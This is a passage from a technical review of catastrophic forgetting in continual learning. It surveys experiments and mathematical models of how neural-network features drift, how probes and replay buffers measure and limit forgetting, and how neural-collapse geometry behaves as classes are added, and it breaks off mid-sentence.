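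Much of the loss came from the running averages in the batch normalisation layers rather than from changes in the trained weights. Kalb and Beyerer recomputed these averages on a mixture of old and new images and left the weights unchanged. This restored 19.4 of the 33.2 points lost to rain and 12.7 of the 26.1 lost to night scenes, but only 5.8 of the 28.0 lost to fog. They also prevented much of the early drift by randomly altering the images of clear scenes during training, including their colours. The loss after rain then fell from 33.2 to 10.7 points, although the later training on rain was the same. The first layers had presumably already learned to disregard brightness and colour, so they needed to change less.

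The distinction between new classes and new inputs does not fully explain these results. Ramasesh and colleagues also kept the categories fixed when they replaced dolphins with whales, and the late layers still changed most. Whales and dolphins differ in shape, while rain and fog alter the brightness, colour and fine texture of the whole image, the properties that early layers respond to. The layers that drift most seem to be the ones whose input or role has changed.

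### How much the features lose

None of this shows how much the features passed to the output layer degrade for an old task. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* reports several experiments, the smallest of which is the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, where a probe lost 5.7 points while the output lost more than 20. Davari, Asadi and colleagues also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes, with many passes through each task's data. They compared plain training with replay and with learning without forgetting (LwF), which trains the network to keep giving its earlier outputs on the new images.

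| Accuracy on the first task after ten tasks | Output layer | Fresh linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| LwF | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Replay, 20 stored images per class | 61.3% | 76.0% |

Replay improves output accuracy by 40 points over no protection, but it improves probe accuracy, which measures the quality of the features, by only 11 points. Replay's output accuracy is also well below its probe accuracy, a gap that later mathematical work on replay tries to explain. Making the network four times as wide barely improved output accuracy, to 21.2%, but raised probe accuracy to 70.5%.

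In a sequence of 200 small tasks drawn from ImageNet, plain training eventually caught up with LwF in first-task probe accuracy. Training with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away, gave higher accuracy than either. With no stored images during training, it also ended with higher first-task probe accuracy than replay with five images per class. Davari, Asadi and colleagues showed that such features can be used for classification. After the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, they gave a contrastively trained network five images of each old class and classified test images by the nearest class average. This scored 48.0% on the first task, compared with 20.8% for the ordinary network's output. They concluded that unprotected features undergo "minimal forgetting".

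In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) asked how features move when they remain useful but no longer match the old output layer. They trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 and then on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, with a new output layer for each, and repeated this five times with different assignments of classes to tasks. After every task, they fitted fresh readouts for all tasks. They counted any drop in a fresh readout's accuracy as true forgetting, and the gap in accuracy between the fresh and original readouts as misalignment. Misalignment accounted for more of the accuracy loss than true forgetting did.

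They then used Procrustes alignment to find the rotation, shift and uniform scaling that best returned a task's features to their positions just after learning. Applying this transformation closed about half of the accuracy gap between the original readout and a fresh one. For example, if the original readout scored 40% and a fresh one 60%, realigning the features would bring the original to about 50%. About half of the misalignment therefore came from movements that preserve the layout of the images, and the rest came from changes that deformed the layout but left the classes separable. This breakdown excludes the lost accuracy that even a fresh readout could not recover.

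A wider last hidden layer reduced all three kinds of change. Anthes and colleagues suggested that repairing the readout might address forgetting without restricting the learning of new tasks. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports similar evidence at the level of concepts. In a ten-task sequence on Tiny ImageNet, applying a linear map to the drifted features raised probe accuracy throughout and restored a substantial fraction of the concept information. A linear map cannot create information about an image, so whatever it restored was still in the features. The number of concepts restored varied from run to run.

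### The change of baseline

A newly trained probe can do well on an old task for two reasons. The network may have kept what it learned from that task, or its features may be good enough in general to handle classes it was never trained on. Anthes and colleagues saw the second effect in their data, where probes did fairly well on tasks the network had not yet been trained on.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, built their reply on this point. They divide the accuracy lost after a task by the accuracy gained while learning it:

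relative forgetting = (accuracy just after − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after − accuracy just before).

Suppose a network has learned several tasks and now learns to tell five new instruments apart. The numbers below are invented.

| | Before the task | Just after | Much later | Points gained | Points lost | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 20% | 85% | 25% | 65 | 60 | 92% |
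| Fresh linear probe | 72% | 86% | 73% | 14 | 13 | 93% |

The output layer's accuracy falls by more than four times as many points as the probe's, but both lose the same share of what training on the task added. The output layer starts at chance because it has not been trained on these instruments. The probe starts at 72% because it is trained on labelled examples of them, using features the network learned elsewhere. Those 72 points did not come from training on the task, so keeping them is not evidence that the network remembers it.

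The formula can exaggerate small losses. If a task improves the features by only one point, losing that point counts as 100% forgetting. Relative forgetting is useful for measuring whether a network retains what it learns, but estimating how well a repaired output layer would perform requires the plain probe accuracy.

Hess and colleagues tested the idea on MiniImageNet, split into 20 tasks of five classes. They trained the network on 19 tasks without protection against forgetting, held out the last to test general ability, and repeated this with five different splits. From about the third or fourth task onwards, the features lost nearly everything they had gained, and this share was at least as large as the share the output lost. Only the first few tasks looked robust. This matters for the earlier claims because most of the curves that Davari, Asadi and colleagues published follow the first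 task.

Even the first task's robustness had little to do with memory. For each of the first nine tasks, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence without that task, then compared the two networks' probe accuracy on it. The network trained on the first task led by 23.4 points right after that task, but by only 0.1 points at the end of the sequence. For the sixth task, the lead shrank from 13.2 points to 1.0. None of the nine final leads exceeded 2.3 points, and the uncertainties were too large to tell whether any lead remained. A network that had never trained on a task thus ended up with features almost as good for it as one that had. The network seemed to retain general knowledge about images from the first task, which it could also learn from every later task.

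Anthes and colleagues report a finding that seems to contradict this result. After their network learned each task, fresh readouts stayed more accurate through several further tasks than they had been just before that task, which they took as a sign that the new information persisted. But the later tasks also improve the features, so separating what the network kept from what it learned afterwards requires a comparison with a network that skipped the task, rather than with the network's own past. Their network may still have kept more, because it started from CIFAR-10 and was much smaller.

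Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) repeated the probe experiment with a ResNet on CIFAR-100 in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* and found the same main result. Averaged over five runs, probe accuracy on the fifth task rose when the network trained on that task, then soon fell back to its level before that training. They found the same rise and fall when they looked separately at unusual training images, which a network normally classifies correctly only if it has trained on them.

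*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) returns to the view that old knowledge mostly survives but becomes inaccessible, while accepting that a successful probe doesn't prove this. It adds probes at every layer and an experiment that resets the classifier to measure how much performance returns. These tests show more directly what can be recovered from the network, but not whether the recovered ability came from the old task or from later ones, so they don't refute the exclusion result.

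The two positions are compatible on the facts. After a network forgets an old task, its features are often still good enough for a new output layer to do well on that task. In the experiments that tested this, the features were good enough mainly because the tasks had much in common. They should be less useful when tasks have little in common, since no later task would restore what the network lost. Davari, Asadi and colleagues themselves called for tests on less similar tasks.

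### Following single features in an artificial world

With natural images, nobody knows exactly which features two tasks share. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, avoided this problem by generating data from 50 artificial features. Each example combined a few of these features, and a fixed random network converted the combination into a signal of 2,000 numbers. A second network learned to sort the signals into 25 classes. Each task had its own set of features, so an earlier task's features appeared in later training only through the few old examples kept for replay. The second network's representation had only a few dimensions, nine in one version and five in another, so the features had to share directions, which is called superposition.

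Because they had built the generator, the researchers could switch on one feature at a time and record the activation vector wᵢ it produced. Its length is the strength of the feature, and its overlap with the rest is

Sᵢ = Σ over j ≠ i of (wⱼ · wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖)².

If one feature is at (2, 0) and the only other is at (0.6, 0.8), the first has strength 2 and overlap 0.36. Overlap fell briefly whenever a new task began, then grew past its earlier level. This timing fits what Caccia and colleagues observed, that old features change abruptly when new classes appear. Overlap was also greater when each example had fewer active features, since features that seldom occur together can share a direction with little interference.

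Wasilewski and colleagues then fitted an equation for how fast each feature gained or lost strength. Features that were both weak and heavily overlapped with others faded fastest, especially soon after they first appeared in training. Strong features persisted even when they shared their direction with many others, so it is risky to infer forgetting from overlap alone.

The fitted equation varied between runs, but its main effects kept the same direction. A bigger limitation is that the study measures fading as loss of vector length and does not connect it to accuracy. The model could still classify correctly using a feature that had shrunk by half.

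### Whether the features had to move

Tracking shows where and when features move in a network trained one way, but not whether the network could have learned the new task equally well with less movement, because no version with less movement was trained. Several of these studies included comparisons relevant to this question.

Ramasesh and colleagues froze the lowest stages of their networks after the first task and trained the rest on the second. Accuracy on the second task barely fell, so those stages did not need to change for the network to learn it. Freezing more stages reduced accuracy. In another experiment, they trained a network on one half of CIFAR-10, then on the other half, then on the first half again, for 90 passes through the data each time. First-task accuracy collapsed in the middle period and recovered quickly afterwards. The ResNet then surpassed a network trained on the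 first half for all 270 passes. Training on the second half had apparently moved the ResNet's features to a better starting point for the first task, even though it made the network's outputs on that task much worse.

Hess and colleagues measured how losing old features affects probe accuracy. They saved a copy of the network after each task, concatenated the features of all the copies and trained a probe on the result. This ensemble learned in the same way as the ordinary network, and its features were as free to move, but every earlier state remained available. On the held-out task, probe accuracy rose over the sequence by 24.9 points for the ordinary network and 36.5 points for the ensemble. The ensemble has many more features, but reducing their number did not change the conclusion. Joint training would be a less clean comparison because it also lets the network contrast classes from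 different tasks. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) uses the same ensemble to separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of seeing the tasks together.

Despite the ensemble's advantage, holding each task's features in place raised accuracy on the unseen task less than using no protection at all. Hess and colleagues tested this with PackNet, which reserves a separate set of weights for each task and never changes them afterwards. PackNet forgot nothing, but its accuracy on the unseen task rose by only 19.5 points. It also learned each task less well, with an average probe accuracy of 79.2% right after training, against 86.0% for the unprotected network. LwF, which constrains the outputs and lets the features move, gained 32.1 points on the unseen task.

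## Mathematical models of how features move

Tracking experiments record where features ended up but cannot show why they moved. Mathematical models simplify a network enough for researchers to calculate its behaviour. Of three recent models, the one by Kim and colleagues gives an upper limit on how far features can move. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, calculate how prolonged training on new classes affects the old ones. Masip and colleagues represent individual concepts as vectors that rotate and shrink.

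### A ceiling on feature movement

The distance D, introduced earlier, is the largest gap left between old and new features after the best linear map T has brought the new ones back. To bound D at layer k, Kim and colleagues start one layer below. Let r be the length of the longest old-task feature vector there, d the largest distance any of those vectors has moved, and ω = d/r. Let W and W′ be the weight matrices of layer k before and after the later training. The layer's output has changed because its inputs changed and because its weights changed, and adding the two contributions gives

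D ≤ min over T of ( d · ‖TW′‖ + r · ‖TW′ − W‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector.

The next step assumes that some T turns W′ back into W. For a square matrix this asks little, since any invertible W′ allows T = WW′⁻¹. The researchers also fitted such maps to the weights of trained networks, and the mismatch fell almost to zero. T can then make TW′ equal to sW for any number s. With s = 1, the map undoes the change in weights and leaves the error from the changed inputs, d‖W‖. With s = 0, it sends every feature to zero, and the error is r‖W‖. They chose s = 1/(1 + ω²), which leads to

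D ≤ μcR · (ω² + ω) / (ω² + 1).

R is the length of the longest old-task feature vector at layer k. The constants μ and c are each at least 1 and depend on how much the network shrinks the old task's activations as they pass through it.

The fraction is 0 when no features have moved and 1 when ω = 1. It peaks at about 1.21 when ω is about 2.4, then falls towards 1. (The paper gives the peak as 1 + √2/4, or 1.35, which does not match its formula.) So if features move further with every task, the bound rises and then levels off.

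We can infer very little about memory from this levelling off. In any network, T = 0 gives D ≤ R, because the distance from a vector to zero is its length. The plateau, μcR, is at least R, so the bound would hold equally for a network that had erased everything. The small hump comes from the choice of s. The error d·s + r·(1 − s) is linear in s, so the best choice is always 0 or 1, and the bound tightens to μcR · min(ω, 1), which rises linearly until ω = 1 and is constant after that.

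To convert ω into a number of tasks, Kim and colleagues assume that displacement grows in proportion to the number of later tasks. Guha and Lakshman proved that displacement grows no faster than this, but nobody has proved that it grows as fast. The assumption rules out successive steps that cancel or are perpendicular.

A further assumption concerns width. Training on one task changes each layer's weights by a relative amount of at most γm^(−β), where m is the width and γ and β are positive constants. The changes add up from layer to layer, and the number of tasks Δt needed to reach the peak satisfies

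1/Δt ≤ (√2 − 1) · γm^(−β) · Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (λμc)ⁱ / λ,

where λ is the largest factor by which later training has increased any layer's weight norm. The right-hand side grows with the layer number k and falls with the width m. It is a speed limit: early layers and wide networks cannot reach the peak before a certain time, while late layers and narrow networks may get there sooner but don't have to.

Researchers trained a small ResNet with nine blocks on CIFAR-100 and on a reduced ImageNet, each split into 50 tasks, and tracked the drop in probe accuracy on the first task. The drop grew for about ten tasks and then stayed within a band. It levelled off sooner in blocks closer to the output and took longer to do so in networks with more channels. These times are approximate because they were read off the first peak of a fitted fourth-degree polynomial.

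The probe drop was also larger in blocks with longer feature vectors, as expected if forgetting followed the plateau μcR. But doubling the length of every feature doubles D without removing any information, so a large D in a late layer may partly reflect the scale of its features.

These tests follow only the first task, which Hess and colleagues found to be unusually robust. Kim and colleagues found that the final network's features were much closer to those learned on the first task than an untrained network's were, and concluded that the network had kept much of what it learned. A network trained only on the later tasks would have been a stricter comparison.

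### Old classes as classes never learned

Lanzillotta and colleagues build on neural collapse, a pattern that appears when a classifier keeps training long after it has stopped making mistakes on its training data. The feature vectors of each class converge to their average. Measured from their common centre, the class averages form a simplex, with equal lengths and equal angles between them, and the output layer's weight vectors align with them. For K classes, these centred averages span a subspace of K − 1 dimensions, called the active subspace, S. With three instruments, S is a plane, even if each feature vector has 512 numbers.

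The loss on one training image depends on its feature vector z through the class scores, so its gradient is

∂L/∂z = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) Aᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and Aᵢ is the weight vector of class i. The gradient is a weighted sum of the weight vectors, which all lie in S after collapse. The gradient therefore has no component orthogonal to S. Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that S stops rotating and that the part of each feature vector orthogonal to S stays fixed.

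That conclusion needs one more condition, because training moves features only by changing weights, and one weight can affect features in many directions. Suppose a single weight θ produces the feature vector (θ, θ) and the loss depends only on the first coordinate. Every update that moves the first coordinate also moves the second, although the second does not affect the loss. The conclusion holds only if the weight changes that move features within S do not also move them outside S, including for old images no longer in the training data. Real networks can satisfy this condition only approximately.

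Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, adds a second effect. With step size η and decay strength λ, the update is

θ ← θ − η(∇L + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L.

Outside S the loss gradient contributes nothing, which leaves only the multiplication by 1 − ηλ. If features are roughly proportional to the weights, the component z⊥ outside S shrinks by the same factor:

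z⊥(t) = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t₀) · z⊥(t₀),

where t₀ is the step at which collapse set in. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 the factor is 0.99995, and about 37% remains after 20,000 steps. The ResNets in the paper's CIFAR-100 experiments used λ = 0.0001, which would leave about 82% after the same number of steps, and each task took only about 15,600.

The proportionality is a rough approximation. In a ten-layer ReLU network with no bias terms, shrinking every weight by some factor shrinks the features by that factor's tenth power, so the decay would be about ten times as fast. Normalisation layers reduce the decay because they cancel changes of scale.

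To apply this to forgetting, Lanzillotta and colleagues propose that without replay, the average feature vector of an old class has no component in S, like that of a class the network never learned. They checked this on CIFAR-100 by projecting class averages onto S throughout training. Soon after each switch of task, the projections of the old classes fell to nearly zero, where those of classes from future tasks already were. Any remaining difference between the average feature vectors of pianos and guitars must then lie outside S.

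They measure how separable two such classes are with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the class averages divided by the total variance within the classes:

SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂).

The distance between the averages shrinks with weight decay. Part of the variance lies inside S, where it scales with B, the squared length of the current classes' averages. Leaving out constants, the ratio after n steps is

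SNR ~ 1 / ( 1 + B / (1 − ηλ)^(2n) ).

If B = 1, it falls from 0.5 to 0.12 by the time 37% of the outside component remains. Weight decay thus has opposing effects in the model, because it shrinks the old signal but also keeps B from growing.

The ratio is only a lower bound on separability, so it can fall without the classes becoming harder to separate. It counts variance inside S as noise, but a linear classifier can ignore those directions. Outside S, the model shrinks every feature vector by the same factor, which leaves the classes as separable as before. In this model, weight decay therefore weakens old information without destroying it. Practical probes may still miss a very weak signal because they usually penalise large weights.

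The experiments also did not show the expected effect of B. B grew as new classes arrived, apparently because their output weights started much shorter than the trained ones. Under the formula, this growth should worsen forgetting. When the researchers gave new weights the same length as the old ones, B stopped growing, but forgetting and test accuracy hardly changed.

### Why small replay buffers help the features most

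To describe replay, Lanzillotta and colleagues model the features of an old class as a mixture in which a share π behaves like collapsed training data and the rest like a class never learned. After long training the signal-to-noise ratio no longer tends to zero. Up to a constant it tends to

(π / (1 − π))²,

which is 0.06 for π = 0.2 and 1 for π = 0.5. The paper presents this as a guarantee that any replay at all preserves separability. Most of the guarantee is already in the assumption that even a tiny buffer gives a positive π to images it does not contain.

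The experimental evidence for the claim is stronger. The group trained ResNets and a vision transformer, some of them pretrained, on ten-task versions of CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and CUB-200 (bird photographs), and varied the share of old data kept in a replay buffer. When the tasks shared one output layer, the probe had to tell apart the classes from all tasks. Small buffers prevented most representation forgetting. Output forgetting declined far more slowly as the buffer grew, and the gap between the two closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. The gap was much smaller when each task had its own output head, and pretrained networks showed almost no representation forgetting at any buffer size.

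The proposed explanation is that a small buffer gives the output layer too little data to place the boundary between classes well. Suppose the buffer holds three photographs of pianos and three of guitars. Training pulls each trio into a tight cluster, and many different boundaries separate the two clusters perfectly. Other photographs of pianos and guitars still spread out in directions that can't be inferred from the stored ones, so many of those boundaries misclassify some of them. A probe has all the old data, so it can find a boundary that accounts for the spread.

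To test this, Lanzillotta and colleagues built classifiers for Tiny ImageNet from the class averages and the covariance, which describes how features vary within classes, using either the true values or estimates from the buffer. Accuracy fell sharply when they discarded the covariance, even with the true averages, and fell further with the buffer's averages, which lay too far from the centre. A classifier that took both quantities from the buffer did worse than the network's own output layer. They suggest that correcting these distortions could replace much of the stored data, but they did not build a method to do this.

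A small buffer protected the features less well in one experiment, where the group reduced the features to ten dimensions, split CIFAR-100 into four tasks of 25 classes, and replayed 5% of the old data.

| Setting | Output forgetting (points) | Representation forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |

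With 25 classes and only ten dimensions, S can fill the whole space, leaving the model nowhere outside S to keep old information. The change-of-baseline problem also applies to the main results, since features that gained little from a task have little to lose. The theory describes the end of training on each task. It leaves out the first steps after a switch, which its authors think are probably central to how forgetting begins.

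### Concepts as arrows that turn and fade

Masip and colleagues give each concept i a direction φᵢ and let fᵢ be how strongly the concept is present in an input. The feature vector is z = Σ fᵢφᵢ, and a readout vector w turns it into a prediction ŷ = ⟨w, z⟩. Training adjusts w and every φᵢ directly, so the model omits the layers that would normally compute these directions.

How well a linear readout can isolate a concept depends on the concept's allocated capacity, introduced earlier. Two feature vectors of equal length at 60 degrees each have a capacity of 0.8. If one shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5 and the other's rises to 0.94. If the vectors were at right angles, the same shrinkage would leave both capacities at 1, and a readout with larger weights could compensate for it.

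With squared error as the loss, one training step on a new task changes a concept's direction by

Δφᵢ = −η · E[(ŷ − y)fᵢ] · w,

where E is the average over the new task's data and y is the correct answer. In the best case the concept never appears in the new task. Then fᵢ is always 0 and φᵢ does not move. In the worst case the concept keeps appearing and the new readout responds to it, but it now points to the opposite answer or to none.

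Suppose the feature "keyboard" is represented by the vector (1, 0), which is also the old task's readout. In the new task, keyboards appear in the background of violin photographs, where they should not affect the answer, and the new readout is w = (0.6, 0.8). A keyboard then wrongly adds 0.6 to the prediction. If w stays fixed, training moves the keyboard vector parallel to w until this contribution is zero, at (0.64, −0.48). The vector has then turned by 37 degrees and lost a fifth of its length, and its contribution to the old readout has fallen from 1 to 0.64.

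Every update runs along w, so a concept at right angles to w is unaffected. Real networks have many readouts, and each one can remove a direction in which concepts are unaffected. In simulations by Masip and colleagues, adding readouts increased forgetting. In class-incremental learning, images from the new task should also score zero for every old class, which pushes any active concept away from the old readouts. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this push weakens once the network is confident that the new images do not belong to old classes.

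The main simulation packed 80 concepts into 20 dimensions and ran through five tasks. When tasks shared no concepts, there was almost no forgetting. When tasks shared all their concepts, the relative loss on old tasks was 21% if the concepts meant the same thing in every task, 33% if their meanings were reversed and 36% if they were unrelated. Unrelated meanings did slightly more harm than reversed ones, probably because training on a task that doesn't use a concept does nothing to preserve it.

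Even the 21% loss came mostly from the old readouts, which overshot because the feature vectors had grown longer. A newly trained probe lost almost nothing. With reversed meanings, the new probe lost 16%, even though the concepts' capacity had risen. Capacity therefore does not measure everything an old task needs, because each concept can become easier to read while a particular combination of them becomes harder to read.

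In this account, depth worsens fading because a concept's direction at one layer depends on all the layers before it. If each of ten layers weakens a concept by 5%, only about 60% of its strength remains. Any single layer can cause fading, while keeping the direction intact requires all the layers to change together. Masip and colleagues conjectured this and tested it by adding linear layers, which add depth without letting the network compute anything new. Capacity collapsed when tasks shared concepts that had lost their relevance. Some forgetting appeared even when tasks shared none, seemingly because the feature vectors grew longer, which made the old readouts inaccurate.

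The case study applied these ideas to a six-layer vision transformer that learned CIFAR-10 in five two-class tasks, each with its own output head. For each task, the researchers used the crosscoder described earlier to follow the five concepts that mattered most to that task. The concepts' arrows generally lengthened while the network learned the task and shortened afterwards, but their overlap with other concepts, measured without regard to length, stayed largely stable. Some of the concepts appeared to be backgrounds such as grass and asphalt, which remained active in later tasks, as in the worst case. In a class-incremental version, overlap increased and fading was milder.

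Two earlier layers gained capacity over the sequence of tasks, and their feature vectors grew longer. Ramasesh and colleagues found that early layers were stable, but they used CKA, which ignores uniform growth in length, so the two findings may be compatible.

### Width, depth and weight decay compared

Lanzillotta et al. and Masip et al. reach nearly the same rule in different ways. The rule is that new training moves features only along the directions that the current output layer uses. It is exact in the one-layer concept model, because training can adjust each arrow separately. In a deep network, all the arrows depend on shared weights, so the rule can fail, as it did in the simulations with added layers, where unused concepts also changed.

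Wide networks do better in all three models, but for different reasons. Kim and colleagues assume that the weights of a wide network change less with each task. In the other two models, a wider feature vector has more directions that new tasks do not use. The features of a wide network should move less under the first explanation, but under the second they may move just as far and do less damage. None of the three papers tests one explanation against the other.

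Kim and colleagues' evidence on depth comes from comparing layers within one network, while Masip and colleagues compare networks with different numbers of layers. Both reason that changes build up from layer to layer. In the street scenes that Kalb and Beyerer studied, however, the earliest layers changed most and later layers partly undid the change. A bound that only adds changes together cannot describe this correction.

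In the neural-collapse model, only weight decay causes shrinkage outside S. Fading can also have other causes, because Masip and colleagues trained their vision transformer without weight decay and its concepts still faded. The gradients of the new tasks must have caused that fading.

The two papers also seem to disagree about whether the main problem is the output layer or fading features. Part of the difference comes from their tests. In the readout test described earlier, Masip and colleagues realigned the old readout with the moved concepts but kept its original weighting. Lanzillotta and colleagues fitted a new classifier, which can also amplify a faded concept. Such a concept can therefore count as lost in the first test but preserved in the second. The vision transformer was also trained without replay, the method that kept old classes separable in the other experiments.

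### When the output layer weakens later learning

In these models the output layer mostly suffers from drift, but its weights also determine how strongly a new task can move the features. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, studied this in language models, where the output layer has one weight vector for every token in the vocabulary. Let gᵢ = yᵢ − pᵢ be the error for token i. The signal that reaches the features is Σ gᵢAᵢ, and every earlier layer learns through it. The researchers measure how much of the error gets through as

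R_D = E[ ‖Σ gᵢAᵢ‖² / ‖g‖² ],

averaged over the data D of some task.

This can fail even with two tokens. If their weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the error is (0.5, −0.5), the signal is (0.5, −0.5) and the ratio is 1. If training has turned the weight vectors to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the same error sends the earlier layers a signal of only (0.1, −0.1), which is a fifth as large, and the ratio is 0.04.

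Ren and colleagues measured this ratio while training on about 100 million tokens of medical text from PubMed. It fell for three kinds of material outside the training data (school mathematics, programming and general questions) but did not fall comparably for PubMed. Later checkpoints also learned the three outside tasks more slowly, while their ability to learn from PubMed did not deteriorate in the same way. The output layer had apparently adapted to the directions that medical text uses and become less responsive along others.

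The correlation could have another cause, so the researchers restored the output layer to its original values before training on the new task. This recovered part of the lost learning ability, and resetting the last four layers as well helped only a little more. Across models, tasks and checkpoints, the further the ratio had fallen, the more the reset tended to help, with a rank correlation of 0.83, or 0.73 for the outside tasks alone. Because the recovery was partial, other changes in the network must also have slowed learning. Ren and colleagues used the reset to locate the problem and do not propose it as a remedy, since it does not show how to recover plasticity while keeping what the model learned during the long training.

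## Arguments that the best final model needs moved features

A continual learner could avoid drift altogether by freezing its feature extractor after the first task. Many researchers argue that this reduces accuracy because later tasks need features that the extractor did not learn from the first task, though this claim is easy to overstate.

Call an extractor h sufficient if some output layer C on top of it reaches the highest accuracy, over all tasks together, that any extractor h′ of the same design allows:

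max over C of accuracy(C ∘ h) = max over C and h′ of accuracy(C ∘ h′).

If h is not sufficient, the most accurate model must, by definition, have a different extractor. That extractor may still give old inputs the same features as before. Suppose the old extractor gives pianos, an old class, and violins, a new class, the same feature vector. One of the two has to move before an output layer can tell them apart, but it could be the violins. An argument that old features must move therefore has to show both that the old extractor is insufficient and that the necessary change affects old inputs.

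### Features that neither task teaches

Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019) studied methods such as EWC, which store no old data, in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*. They imagine a network that first learns to tell white cats from black cats, and then white dogs from black dogs. Colour is enough for each task, so neither requires a feature that separates white cats from white dogs, but a class-incremental learner needs one at the end.

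In general, for an old image x of class i and any new class j, the final model must satisfy

⟨h(x), Aᵢ⟩ > ⟨h(x), Aⱼ⟩.

No training step can compare the two sides of the inequality, because the weight vector Aⱼ does not exist during the first task and x is no longer available during the second. The learner therefore cannot aim to satisfy the inequality or check whether it holds. Training on the new task still changes both sides, however, and may make the inequality true by luck. Lesort and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that training cannot make the inequality true if it is false when the second task starts.

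Their numerical example shows a problem in the output layer rather than in the features. The old classes have feature vectors (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and weight vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The new classes have feature vectors (0, −2) and (−3, −2), for which training finds the weight vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 3). Each pair of weight vectors solves its own task. But the first old point scores 1 for its own class and 4 for the second new class, and the second old point scores 1 for its own class and 3 for the first new class, so both are misclassified. Four weight vectors of length 1, each pointing towards its own class's feature vector, would classify all four points correctly without moving any features.

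The cats and dogs example is a stronger argument. If the extractor computes only colour, +1 for white and −1 for black, it is insufficient, because white cats and white dogs have identical features and no output layer can separate them. The cats' existing features could still stay the same if the extractor added a second number, 0 for every cat and 1 for every dog. White cats would then be at (1, 0) and white dogs at (1, 1). But training on dogs alone doesn't push the network to learn this number, and provides no way to check that it stays at 0 for cats. Deliberately training the network to compute it would require showing it cats and dogs together, for example through replay.

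Lesort and colleagues tested the argument on three tasks of ten classes each: handwritten digits, items of clothing and Japanese characters. When the network was given the task at test time, EWC and two related methods clearly beat plain training. When it had to choose among all 30 classes, they did hardly better than plain training. Replay with 100 stored images per class worked well in both settings. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the three datasets were clearly separated only for the replay network. This fits the missing-feature argument, although imbalance in the output layer would also lower the 30-class scores. The researchers also tuned the strength of the EWC penalties for the easier setting, where the task was given.

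The argument does not apply when the old features already separate the new classes from the old ones. A model may happen to learn such features from a first task with many varied classes, or from pretraining.

### The best angles between class averages

The geometric argument is based on the simplex that class averages form under neural collapse. Take K vectors of length 1 that all make the same angle with one another, and let c be the cosine of that angle. The squared length of their sum is

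K + K(K − 1)c.

A squared length cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1). The simplex reaches this limit, so its angles are the largest possible: 180 degrees for two classes, 120 for three, 96.4 for ten and 90.6 for a hundred.

Pianos and guitars should therefore lie in opposite directions from their common centre. Once saxophones and violins are added, all four classes should be 109.5 degrees apart, which seems to force pianos and guitars closer together. Sezer (2026) proved in *An Impossibility Result for ETF Target Geometry* that at most one vertex can keep its position when a simplex gains a class, because any two that stayed would keep their old angle, which is too wide for the larger simplex.

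This reasoning applies only when new classes arrive. If only the input domain changes, for example from daytime to nighttime photographs of pianos, the features of the new images can go where those of the old ones already are. Lanzillotta and colleagues point out that the number of class averages and the best angles between them stay the same in this case. In their CIFAR-100 experiments with 5% replay, the simplex remained stable in the domain-incremental setting and changed with the number of classes in the class-incremental one.

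Even for new classes, the argument has a gap. The angles depend on the common centre of the class averages, which moves whenever a class arrives. Let the class averages be K perpendicular vectors e₁, …, e_K of length 1, with centre m. Then, for any two different classes i and j,

⟨eᵢ − m, eⱼ − m⟩ = −1/K

‖eᵢ − m‖² = 1 − 1/K

Dividing the first by the second gives a cosine of −1/(K − 1). For example, if pianos are at (1, 0, 0) and guitars are at (0, 1, 0), their centre is (½, ½, 0), and they lie in opposite directions from it. Adding violins at (0, 0, 1) moves the centre to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Measured from this new centre, the three classes are 120 degrees apart, although no piano or guitar has moved.

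The old output weights can also stay unchanged. After neural collapse, the weight vector of class i points along eᵢ − m, but subtracting the same m from every weight vector lowers all the scores for an image equally, so the decision stays the same. A network with one spare dimension for each new class could therefore satisfy the neural collapse geometry without any drift in its old classes. This stops working only when there are more classes than feature dimensions.

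Sezer proved a related result for output layers fitted to frozen features by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The fit can aim at perpendicular target vectors, one per class, or at the vertices of a simplex. Switching from perpendicular targets to a simplex changes the score s_c of each class c to

K/(K − 1) · s_c − 1/(K − 1) · Σ s_k,

where the sum runs over all classes. The subtracted amount is the same for every class, so the ranking and the predictions stay the same. Sezer also tried leaving the old targets in their original, smaller simplex while adding new ones. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 1.0% by the ninth task, with four times as much forgetting as under perpendicular targets. A growing simplex is thus a poor target for anything that has to stay fixed, and perpendicular targets avoid the problem.

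Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse*, built a method on the growing simplex. They keep a set of perpendicular vectors uᵢ, add one for each new class, and compute the target for class i as

√(K/(K − 1)) · (uᵢ − ū),

where ū is the average of all the u vectors. The old uᵢ never change, but the targets shift because ū does. When the number of classes grows from K to K′, each old target turns by an angle whose cosine is

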